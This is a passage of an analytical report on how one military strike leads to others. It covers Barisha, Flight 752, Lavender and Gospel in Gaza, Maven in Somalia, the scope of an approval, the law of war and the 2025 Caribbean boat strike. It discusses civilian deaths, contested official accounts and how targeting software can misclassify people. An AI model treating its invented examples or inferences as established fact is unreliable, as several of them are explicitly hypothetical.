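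The second attack falls between a re-attack and a follow-on strike. The men had been inside the first target, but three people on foot pose a different threat from a moving van and must be identified separately. On the published account, the troops knew little about the men except that they had come out of the van and where they ran. The troops had treated the van as hostile because it kept driving after the warning shots, and the apparent explosions then seemed to confirm that it was. The first attack caused both the explosions and the men's flight.

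#### The Pentagon's position

Central Command maintains that the men were enemy combatants. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that anyone without business there would have stopped and turned around after warning shots, whereas the van accelerated towards the helicopter. The men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands, which the troops took as hostile intent. The men had not opened fire, and the military found no evidence of weapons.

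Dana Pittard, a retired major general who helped lead the fight against Islamic State, told NPR that the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an unknown vehicle. He also said a driver who saw a shot fired in the dark would naturally speed up. If fighters and frightened civilians would both speed up, acceleration is weak evidence of which group a driver belongs to.

The direction the men ran is also weak evidence. Urban said they would not have seemed threatening if they had run away from the compound. But Thomas Gregory, a scholar who has reviewed hundreds of reports of American attacks on Iraqi civilians, told NPR that soldiers in other cases had fired on fleeing civilians because they took them for escaping fighters. These cases show how easily troops can read either direction as hostile, but they involved different soldiers in different places, so they don't show that the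 crew at Barisha would have fired whichever way the men ran.

#### A label that outlived its evidence

Later checks weakened the case against the men. In 2019 a defence official cited initial reports that the van had fired on the helicopters, but in a 2020 email obtained by NPR, an official wrote that there had been no shooting from the van. The Pentagon's reviewers could not determine what the apparent explosion was, and there is no indication that investigators visited the site. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence on the men, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

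Even so, the reviewers kept the classification. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department lawyer, told Estrin that the reviewers had confused whether the troops decided reasonably at the time with whether they hit the wrong people. Troops can act reasonably and still be mistaken, so finding that their decision was reasonable does not establish who the men were.

The reviewers also did not interview Barakat. They discounted outside photographs because these lacked metadata, the information on when and where a picture was taken, which most social media companies remove. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* argues that requiring metadata would be a nearly impossible standard for evidence from a war zone. Its author works for Airwars, which had supplied some of the evidence in the case. Airwars found no request for metadata in 93 earlier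 queries from military reviewers, or in 1,300 released assessments. It is unclear whether the Barisha review set a new rule or was an exception.

Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting. By August 2024 it had received transcripts of NPR's interviews, and Barakat's representatives said they had sent the Defense Department receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the raid. Central Command told NPR that it was "nearing the end" of the review and would make a "final determination" of the men's status, according to *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024). In November 2026 Shabibi reported that the results had never been released.

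The men's status remains officially disputed. Larry Lewis, who told Estrin that he had read thousands of such cases, considers this one a misidentification. The receipts and the absence of weapons support his view, and the military has published no intelligence linking the men to an armed group.

#### What AI is reported to have done

Manson's book is the only source for the claim that Maven detected the van, and NPR's account of the Pentagon report doesn't mention Maven. Nothing published indicates that Maven recommended either strike, classed the van as hostile, interpreted the explosions or picked out the men on foot.

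Barisha is a documented case of people carrying a doubtful identification from one attack to the next, after software had reportedly drawn their attention to the target. A system that also proposed the second strike might make this error more likely, but that is only an inference. The inference is strongest for a system that stores the label "hostile vehicle" after the first strike and uses it to score anyone who gets out. A system that required a new identification for each person would make the error less likely than it was that night.

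### The second missile at Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 within minutes of its departure from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit fired two missiles. No AI system is known to have recommended either launch, but the launches were so close together that the timing of the error is unusually clear.

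About four hours before it shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. According to Iran's final report, the missile unit's radar was misaligned by 105 degrees. With that error, an airliner climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the unit, would have appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Canada lost 55 citizens, and its intelligence and weapons specialists examined this explanation for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). They found it consistent with what they knew of the unit.

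The Canadian team's timeline draws largely on Iran's reports.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | The flight receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:12 | The aircraft takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The missile operator classes it as a threat, probably a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre, according to Iran, but the message does not arrive |
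| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator launched the second missile 30 seconds after the first, and 13 seconds after the first appeared to detonate. The timeline lists no new attempt to identify the aircraft between the launches and no further call to the centre, so the second launch appears to have relied on the identification made before the first. Seeing the target still flying would have been a reason to fire again at a cruise missile, but not evidence that the target was one.

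The second missile may not have added to the harm. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) quotes a passage in which Iran's investigators named the launch of two missiles as the cause of the crash. But they attributed the damage to the first missile, and Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that they thought the second probably "did not affect the aircraft". The Canadian team could not confirm what damage the second missile did.

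The operator could probably still have corrected the mistake after the second launch. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, another edition of the Canadian team's report, says missile experts advised the team that he could likely have kept a missile from hitting by ending its radar guidance. But he would have needed a reason to doubt what the aircraft was, and his radar would have kept giving him the same wrong direction. A second operator at the same screen would have had the same problem.

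The military had received a request to clear the flight about 20 minutes before the launches, so the coordination centre might have recognised the aircraft if the operator's message had arrived. Iran's interim report of July 2020 described the shoot-down as a chain of errors and concluded that the missile would not have been launched if the operator had recognised the target as a passenger aircraft (WGBH, *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane*, 2020).

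The operator and his commanders probably had earlier chances to find the fault. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752 that day, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the unit moved to a new position. If the radar was already misaligned, they too would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The Government of Canada team reasons that the operator very likely asked his commanders about some of them. If so, the commanders may have correctly identified each airliner without asking why airliners kept appearing from the south-west. Iran disputes part of this, saying the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off.

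Much of the account still depends on Iran's own statements. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, presented the assessment of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which had only limited access to the investigation. They called the misalignment a plausible explanation but noted that Iran had not provided evidence for it or explained how it happened.

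### When a second look corrects the first

Some would object that a second strike should be safer than the first. By then, officers have had more time to watch the target and seen how it reacted, and other people may have joined the discussion. Each of these can expose a mistake, so a first strike made in error need not lead to another.

A new source of data helps if its errors have different causes from those of the old one. The fault in the Iranian radar would have affected every further reading the operator took from it, but not an infrared camera or a list of departing flights. Software that reruns the same model on the same video has the same weakness as repeated readings from one radar.

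A new analyst helps if they can reach their own conclusion. If they are asked to confirm that the launcher is still working, they start from the belief that it is a launcher. They may notice the timber if they see the video without the label and have to identify the vehicle themselves. They also need to be able to answer "unknown", and somebody has to stop the second strike if they do.

Time helps if people use it to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the strike, such as where the van came from or who had used the building the week before. More video of men running from the explosion adds little. After Barisha, officials had months to reconsider. They withdrew the claim that the van had fired, but they kept the classification and never spoke to the survivor.

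There may also be no time for a proper second look. If the men at Barisha had been fighters running to join a battle, waiting for a new sensor or another analyst could have led to American deaths. A commander may judge that the danger justifies firing again at once, but both strikes then depend on a single identification, and the commander should not treat the absence of new doubts as a second confirmation.

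## When strikes produce new targets

At Barisha, the second attack hit men who had just climbed out of the first target. A strike can also lead to new targets less directly, by changing how people nearby move, gather and make calls. If software treats those changes as signs of membership in an armed group, people can end up on a target list because of how they reacted to a strike.

### The feedback loop

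Suppose a missile hits the warehouse from the earlier example at night and kills a watchman. His brother calls eleven relatives before dawn. Two families from across the road move in with cousins, and the next day 30 men gather for the funeral. A neighbour who fears someone is tracking his phone buys another. Phone records and drone video capture all of this. The software compares the data with patterns it associates with fighters, such as contact with a known target or a sudden change of phone, and the scores of the brother, the neighbour and the cousins' house all rise. If an officer approves a strike on any of them, the process starts again around a new site.

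Monitoring these calls can also lead to real fighters. If the warehouse did hold missiles, the watchman's commander may be among the callers, so intelligence staff have good reason to listen. But relatives and commanders do many of the same things after an explosion, so behaviour that helped identify fighters the week before may reveal very little that night.

In an invented example, 5% of the adults in a district are fighters. On an ordinary night, 20% of fighters and 2% of everyone else make a burst of calls after midnight, so someone who does this has a 34% chance of being a fighter. On the night after a strike, 80% of fighters and 60% of everyone else do it, and the chance falls to about 7%. There are also about 21 times as many callers that night, and software that still uses the ordinary night's rates will assign each of them a 34% chance.

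### How many strikes follow from one

Let *r* be the average number of further approved strikes that each strike leads to. One initial strike leads to *r* more, each of those leads to *r* more, and so on. The average total, counting the first strike, is:

> 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The formula holds while *r* is below 1. As *r* approaches 1, the average grows without limit, and above 1 some chains would never end.

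| Further strikes per strike (*r*) | Average total from one initial strike | Chains that end with the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

The last column assumes that further strikes occur independently and at random around the average (a Poisson distribution). On that assumption, when *r* is 0.9, more than half of all chains stop after one or two strikes, but a few very long ones raise the average to ten. An officer who reviewed a handful of cases would probably conclude that strikes rarely lead to others.

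In the simplest case, *r* is the number of new candidates that each strike produces, times the share of them that officers approve. If a strike produces three candidates and officers approve 30%, *r* is 0.9 and the average chain is 10 strikes long. Small changes in *r* affect the length of the chain most when *r* is close to 1. If a software update raises the number of candidates to 3.2, *r* becomes 0.96 and the average chain grows to 25 strikes. If officers instead approve only 20% of the three candidates, *r* falls to 0.6 and the average chain shrinks to 2.5 strikes.

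How quickly one strike leads to the next also matters, because wars and orders end. With an *r* of 0.9 and a campaign of 38 days, the length of the first campaign in Iran, one initial strike leads to an average total of about 4.7 strikes before the campaign ends if each link in the chain takes a week, and about 9.8 if each link takes a day. The total rises even though the software proposes no more names per strike and the officers are no less strict.

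No real chain grows without limit. Aircraft run out of bombs, reviewers can read only so many files in a day, and a commander can order a halt or confine strikes to one district. The attackers may also run out of people and buildings connected to the earlier targets, and the people who remain may stop using phones. But orders can also raise *r*, for instance when headquarters demands a certain number of targets a day.

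### When the number of strikes is fixed

If a force can carry out only 20 strikes a day, feedback cannot increase the total, but it can still affect where they fall. Researchers have studied this problem mathematically in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to recommend where to send patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) starts with one police officer and two districts. It represents the crime records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer finds no crimes in the other district that day, because nobody is there to look.

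A district with more patrols yields more recorded crimes, which bring more patrols. If two districts have the same crime rate, the software never learns this, and the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the rates differ slightly, say 10% in one and 11% in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second.

The same thing happened when the researchers used data from Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 and 379. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. When the simulation gave these reports the same weight as crimes the officer found, the busier district's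 share would be about 60% by the researchers' formula, which is still too high but much closer to the justified share.

PredPol, a commercial policing program that the researchers also tested, borrows its formula from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks:

> Predicted crime rate in a district = *μ* + the sum, over past incidents, of *θωe*^(−*ω* × time since the incident)

Here *μ* is the district's background rate, *ω* sets how quickly the effect of an incident fades, and *θ* is the number of further incidents each incident adds to the forecast over time. The *θ* in the policing formula corresponds to *r*.

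Ensign and colleagues found a remedy that does not require changing the program. If patrols go to one of two districts 90% of the time, staff discard 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of those officers find in the other. In simulations of PredPol, the forecasts then fluctuated around the right proportions, though they remained noisy.

The comparison with war works best when a military sends its drones back to places it has already struck. The drones will find more targets there than elsewhere, partly because they are looking there. A small real difference between two towns could therefore grow into a large difference in how often they are struck.

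The comparison with police patrols fails in several ways. Patrols can return to a district indefinitely, but a strike may destroy its target. Strikes also change the behaviour that sensors record, which could make the feedback stronger, whereas patrols in the model only record crime. The model assumes that every crime an officer finds is real, but a name suggested by software may be a mistake, and nobody may ever find out. The remedy is also hard to apply to strikes. A police department knows how often it sent patrols to each district, but no analyst knows how much of a man's phone activity was due to an earlier strike.

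### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The most detailed public accounts of software that adds people and buildings to target lists are about the Israeli military's use of it in Gaza. They mainly describe the first year of the war, so later practice may differ. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed several tools using officers' public statements, press reports, interviews and material the military had apparently posted online by mistake. The last column of the table is inference.

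| Tool | What it produces | What it reportedly uses | How an earlier strike could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Lists of buildings and other structures | Surveillance data | A suspect who moves house adds another building |
| Lavender | A score for each person's suspected link to an armed group | Data on contacts and behaviour | Displacement and calls after a strike raise scores |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person enters a place, often the family home | Phone location | The person, or the phone, moves to another house |

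Gospel's lists reportedly include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to pressure Hamas through shock. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Gospel as a tool that links a person of interest to places through addresses that recur in reports from different sources. In Gaza, such an address would often be the family home.

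Lavender appears to learn which characteristics the military's existing suspects share and then search the rest of the population for people who have them. Nobody outside the military has a list of these characteristics. Human Rights Watch draws on a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine". Sariel's examples of such characteristics include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

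War makes some of these characteristics much more common. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes within 24 hours. Many must have changed address several times since, and people who lose or cannot charge a phone often borrow or buy another. If Lavender used changes of phone or address, and nobody adjusted for the war, the scores of ordinary displaced people would have risen. Fortune (2024) adds that the system's training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. Their job takes them to bombed buildings, so a system trained on their data might treat such visits as suspicious.

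### Thresholds and the length of the list

Officers reportedly set the score above which Lavender marked a person as a target. To illustrate the effect of that threshold with invented numbers, suppose the software scores a million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 1,940 | 16,940 | 11% |
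| Low | 24,000 | 19,400 | 43,400 | 45% |

Lowering the threshold makes the list two and a half times as long, but marks ten times as many people by mistake. It could also raise *r*, because if many people's scores lie just below the new threshold, a few extra points after a strike will push many of them over it.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on accounts from six intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli news site Ynetnews relayed the officers' claim that the military approved wide use of the system after a random sample put its accuracy at 90%. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be errors. But an accuracy figure holds only for the threshold and conditions under which it was measured, and both may have changed.

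If the officers' accounts are right, human review did little to limit the number of strikes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, five officers working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in just over five days, compared with about ten months at 20 minutes a name.

Superiors also pressed for more targets. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes a source who said superiors kept shouting "bring us more targets". Its sources said that before the war, several officers would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a former member of the target division said staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

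The military also reportedly stopped assessing damage after strikes on lower-ranked people. If so, nobody would have checked whether the marked man was in the house, and the military could not have used the results to refine its 10% error estimate. The omission could also affect later strikes. If a man dies and his brother picks up his phone, a tool that follows the phone may send an alert when the brother gets home. No published account describes such a case, but Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person.

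### The Israeli military's denials

The military disputes much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one, and said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The statement does not address the claim about damage assessment.

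The military's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with what one of its own officers said. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The directive on independent checks is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because staff under pressure can ignore a rule.

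The Israeli military says its Gospel system helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

### Whether anyone has observed the loop

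Evidence supports individual steps in the process by which one strike leads to new targets, but no public source documents the whole sequence from a strike to a new name on a target list.

Strikes and evacuation orders changed how people in Gaza moved, and the military recorded their movements. In October 2023, officers showed journalists a live map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used data from more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each block. Human Rights Watch later found a file in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each block, the file listed population movements and the cumulative number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the file was for, but its contents resembled the data behind the map.

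That map could create another loop, which affects how many strikes officers approve instead of who is named as a target. Officers told the journalists that the map informed what the military could do in a given area and which weapons it would use. Bombing damages phone masts, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so phones stopped working. A block full of people with dead phones could therefore look empty. Officers who expected less civilian harm would approve more strikes there, which would damage more masts. Human Rights Watch warns that such data could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that few civilians remain, though it documents no strike where this happened.

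Scoring is the step with the least evidence. In its statement, the military says that its database produces "up-to-date layers of information", which suggests that new data was added during the war, but it does not say whether behaviour after a strike raised anyone's score. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, so it could not link any of them to a particular strike.

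The length of the lists also has simpler explanations. Abraham (2023), in *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’*, attributed the scale of the destruction to wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian casualties, as well as to AI. A lower threshold or a demand for more targets would lengthen a list even if no strike affected anyone's score. The number of strikes doesn't show whether strikes produced new targets either. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB, and that total could be 22,000 unrelated strikes or 2,200 chains averaging ten strikes each.

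A proper test would need dated copies of the target list and the reasons for each addition. Investigators could then compare people who lived near a strike with similar people who did not, and see whose scores rose afterwards. They would also need to know how many of the newly marked people were fighters, because the list alone would not show whether the loop was finding mostly fighters or mostly people who were not.

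### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia offers a rare before-and-after comparison for the American system. According to Manson, as Shabibi recounts, Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after its arrival, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

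| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page archived in 2025, gives a minimum of 91 deaths for the whole campaign, counting only the better-supported incidents. The two periods compared here add up to 104, so the comparison probably includes some weaker claims. American forces had confirmed only five deaths.

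The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, officers needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either the new rules or the new software could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike.

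Later years suggest that policy strongly affects the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term but only 51 under President Biden, even though the Pentagon was expanding Maven in those years. Trump's defence secretary loosened the rules again in early 2025, and the United States carried out 124 strikes that year, nearly double the previous annual record. A spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase directly to the new rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries also tied civilian casualties to the rules on who may approve a strike and how much harm is acceptable.

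Maven could still have contributed. One of its purposes was to find more targets, and according to Manson's book, its first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

The comparison cannot show whether strikes were leading to other strikes. If none did before Maven, and *r* then rose to 0.58, the same number of initial strikes would produce the observed increase from 64 to 153. Looser rules that allowed 153 unrelated strikes would produce the same increase. Investigators would need to know why officers chose each target to distinguish between these explanations, and the Pentagon rarely discloses even which strikes used AI.

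## What the first approval covers

When an officer agrees to one more strike in a chain, the officer may be making a new decision or carrying out an old one. Which it is depends on the scope of the first approval. That scope has five parts:

- the target, meaning the object or person that the force may attack
- the place where the force may attack it
- the time by which the force must finish
- the means, meaning the weapon and the aircraft or unit that delivers it
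- the expected harm, meaning the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the commander accepted

An order may state only some of these, such as the target and the weapon, and leave the time limit to standing rules or common sense. The wording also matters, because an order to "destroy the launcher" covers a second missile if the first one fails, unlike an order to "fire one missile at the launcher."

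A target can be one particular thing or a whole class of things. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a "specific target group" to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. By the same test, "the launcher and the truck beside it" is specific, while "the launcher and anything that supports it" leaves the person reading the order to decide what counts as support.

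### One launcher and three more targets

In this invented chain, at 14:00 a colonel approves a strike on a missile launcher in a disused quarry outside a village. Staff may strike the launcher until 14:30, in the quarry or on the access track, with the small missiles on the drone overhead. They expect no civilian casualties, because the drone's cameras have shown only soldiers in the quarry all morning. The colonel then turns to another operation and leaves a watch officer in charge.

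At 14:10 a missile destroys the launcher. Two minutes later a truck that had been standing next to it drives off down the track. The software ranks the truck highly because it had been next to the launcher, and recommends firing the drone's second missile at it. The watch officer agrees. The missile lands behind the truck, which gets away.

The truck stops at a house in the village. The software now lists the house as a possible command post. A small missile would not bring the house down, so the software proposes a 500-pound bomb from a jet that can arrive at 14:27, and estimates three civilian casualties. The watch officer agrees again. At 14:40 two pickups and a van pull up at the rubble, and the software proposes them as targets, labeling them enemy reinforcements.

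| Part of the approval | Launcher, 14:10 | Truck, 14:12 | House, 14:27 | Vehicles, 14:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the launcher | Holds | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Place: quarry and track | Holds | Holds | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Time: until 14:30 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Lapsed |
| Means: the drone's small missiles | Holds | Holds | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Expected harm: no civilians | Holds | Unknown, as nobody has identified the driver | Lapsed | Lapsed |

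The colonel's approval stopped applying at the truck, two minutes after the first explosion, because the truck was a different target. Every strike from then on needed a new decision from someone with the authority to make it. The watch officer could easily miss this, because each proposal was closely connected to the previous one. The truck had stood by the launcher, the house was where the truck stopped, and the vehicles had come to the house. The officer would have to compare the proposals with the 14:00 approval to see that all five parts had changed.

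A lapsed approval does not make a strike wrong. The truck may have been carrying spare missiles, and the colonel might have agreed within seconds to hit it. But the colonel would have been making a decision about the truck itself, with a chance to ask who was driving. If someone had described the whole series at 14:00, including a bomb on an occupied house, the colonel might well have approved only the strike on the launcher.

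Software could make this comparison easy by showing the original limits next to each new proposal. Public descriptions of Maven mention no such display, though the system may have one.

### Four hard cases

A second strike on a radar that survived the first is the easiest to fit within the original approval, because the target and place are the same and an order to destroy the radar plainly allows for a second shot. The estimate of harm is less reliable, because staff made it for one missile at an hour when the site was empty, and technicians or farmers may since have come to look. The first strike may also have already achieved the approval's purpose. If it destroyed the antenna but left the cabin intact, the radar has partly survived but no longer threatens aircraft.

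Whether the first approval covers a second strike on a man who jumps out of a burning car depends on whether the commander meant to attack the man or the car. If the target was a named fighter who happened to be in the car, he is still the target when he runs, although he may run into a crowd that nobody included in the estimate of harm. If the target was the car, the approval does not extend to whoever gets out of it, and somebody has to establish who they are. The troops at Barisha had about a minute to do this.

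A second strike on the same target can fall outside the approval if rescuers have arrived. Suppose the launcher in the quarry is damaged but still works, and three neighbours are pulling the driver out of the cab. The launcher, the quarry, the missile and the time limit still match what the colonel approved. But the colonel accepted no civilian casualties, and a second missile would probably cause three. If the new arrivals were soldiers coming to tow the launcher away, the strike might still be acceptable. A label such as "vehicles approaching" doesn't show whether they are soldiers or civilians.

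What a strike would hit can change within an hour even if the grid reference stays the same, because the reference identifies only a patch of ground. An eight-figure military reference describes a square ten metres across, and in an hour a launcher can leave that square and an ambulance can park in it. A buried bunker will still be there, but the street above it may have filled with people. A repeat strike on the same reference still looks like the most routine request, because an officer can copy the old order and change the time. Cases like this are the main argument for approvals that expire.

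### The law on a second strike

The law of war applies separately from the commander's approval. A second missile fired at the radar might be within the approval but still unlawful, for instance if a school bus has stopped beside the radar. An attack on a truck full of missiles might be lawful even though the commander hadn't approved it.

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would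 be excessive.

How these duties apply to a second strike depends partly on whether it counts as a new attack. If it does, officers must verify the target and weigh the harm again. If it is a continuation of the first attack, they must still take constant care to spare civilians and must stop if they learn of facts that rule the attack out. In practice, a continuation requires them to act on what they notice but not to look for more, so an officer in a hurry has a reason to prefer that reading. It is plausible for another missile fired at the same radar 30 seconds later, but very hard to defend for the house in the village, which was a different building with different people in it.

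The weighing of military advantage against civilian harm also changes after a first strike. If the first missile has left the launcher unable to fire, a second brings little further advantage, and any civilians it harms add to those the first one killed. Some states, including Britain, declared on joining the Protocol that the advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. Officers who count several strikes as one attack when judging the advantage ought to add up the civilian harm from all of them too.

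None of the three main parties to the war in Iran is bound by the Protocol as a treaty. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as legally required. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law that these rules include the duties to verify, to weigh the harm, and to cancel or suspend, as well as the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight, in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States has criticised the study's methods, but the Pentagon accepts proportionality and feasible precautions as requirements in its *Law of War Manual*. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much checking is feasible.

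"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law requires less of a pilot under fire than of staff watching live video in an operations centre. Decision support software may therefore increase what the law requires. If a system can find a truck within seconds using several sensors, staff can probably use the same sensors to see who is standing near the truck.

Attackers may not target people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered, have been captured, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. These people lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Running away is not surrender, so a fighter who flees a burning car remains a lawful target unless he is too badly hurt to fight. A civilian who flees was never a lawful target. Medical staff have their own protection, and neighbours who help the wounded keep their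 civilian protection. The Second Geneva Convention, which every state has ratified, also protects shipwrecked members of armed forces. A commander cannot override these rules by wording an approval broadly.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

A dispute among American officials and lawmakers over strikes shows how much can depend on what an order covered. No one has publicly reported that AI played any part in the strikes.

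On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. The first strike killed nine of the 11 people on board, and a later strike killed the two men left alive in the wreckage. That November, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board, and that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had ordered the second strike to comply with Hegseth's order.

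Hegseth rejected the report. He said he had watched the first strike live and left before the second, and he defended Bradley's decision. The White House confirmed the second strike and said Bradley had acted within his authority and the law. Officials gave The New York Times another version. They said Hegseth had ordered a strike that would kill the people and destroy the boat and its cargo, but the order did not address what should happen if the first missile did not do all of that.

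In December Bradley told members of Congress that he had received no order to kill everyone. He also showed them the video, which they interpreted differently. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw two men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could carry on. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two people in clear distress with no means of moving.

There are at least three ways to read the approval. If the target was the boat and its cargo, the second strike attacked floating wreckage again, and someone should have counted the two survivors as expected harm. If the target was the people, the order's wording still covered the survivors. If the approval covered only one strike, Bradley made a new decision himself.

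These readings affect who was responsible, but none of them makes the strike lawful. The *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Defenders of the strike therefore have to show that the men were still taking part in hostilities, or that the boat was a lawful target despite their presence. Many legal scholars object to the whole operation because they reject the administration's claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Without such a conflict, they argue, killing suspected smugglers with the first missile was unlawful too.

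In October 2025 another strike in the same campaign left two survivors. American forces picked them up and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. The campaign's orders evidently allowed a rescue that time.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has a rule for weapons with autonomous functions that resembles a limit on the scope of approval. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and procedures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a time, an area and other relevant limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

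The Department of Defense's first version of the directive, issued in 2012, mentioned only a limit on time. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that the limit on area was new in 2023 and that the wording left room for further constraints. He also noted that the department had softened its standard from the older text, which required the measures to "ensure" this behaviour.

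Suppose the colonel had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds its target, to cover the quarry and the track until 14:30. If the munition had started following the truck into the village, this rule would have required it to break off or request operator input. The directive had no equivalent rule for the watch officer with a ranked list on a screen.

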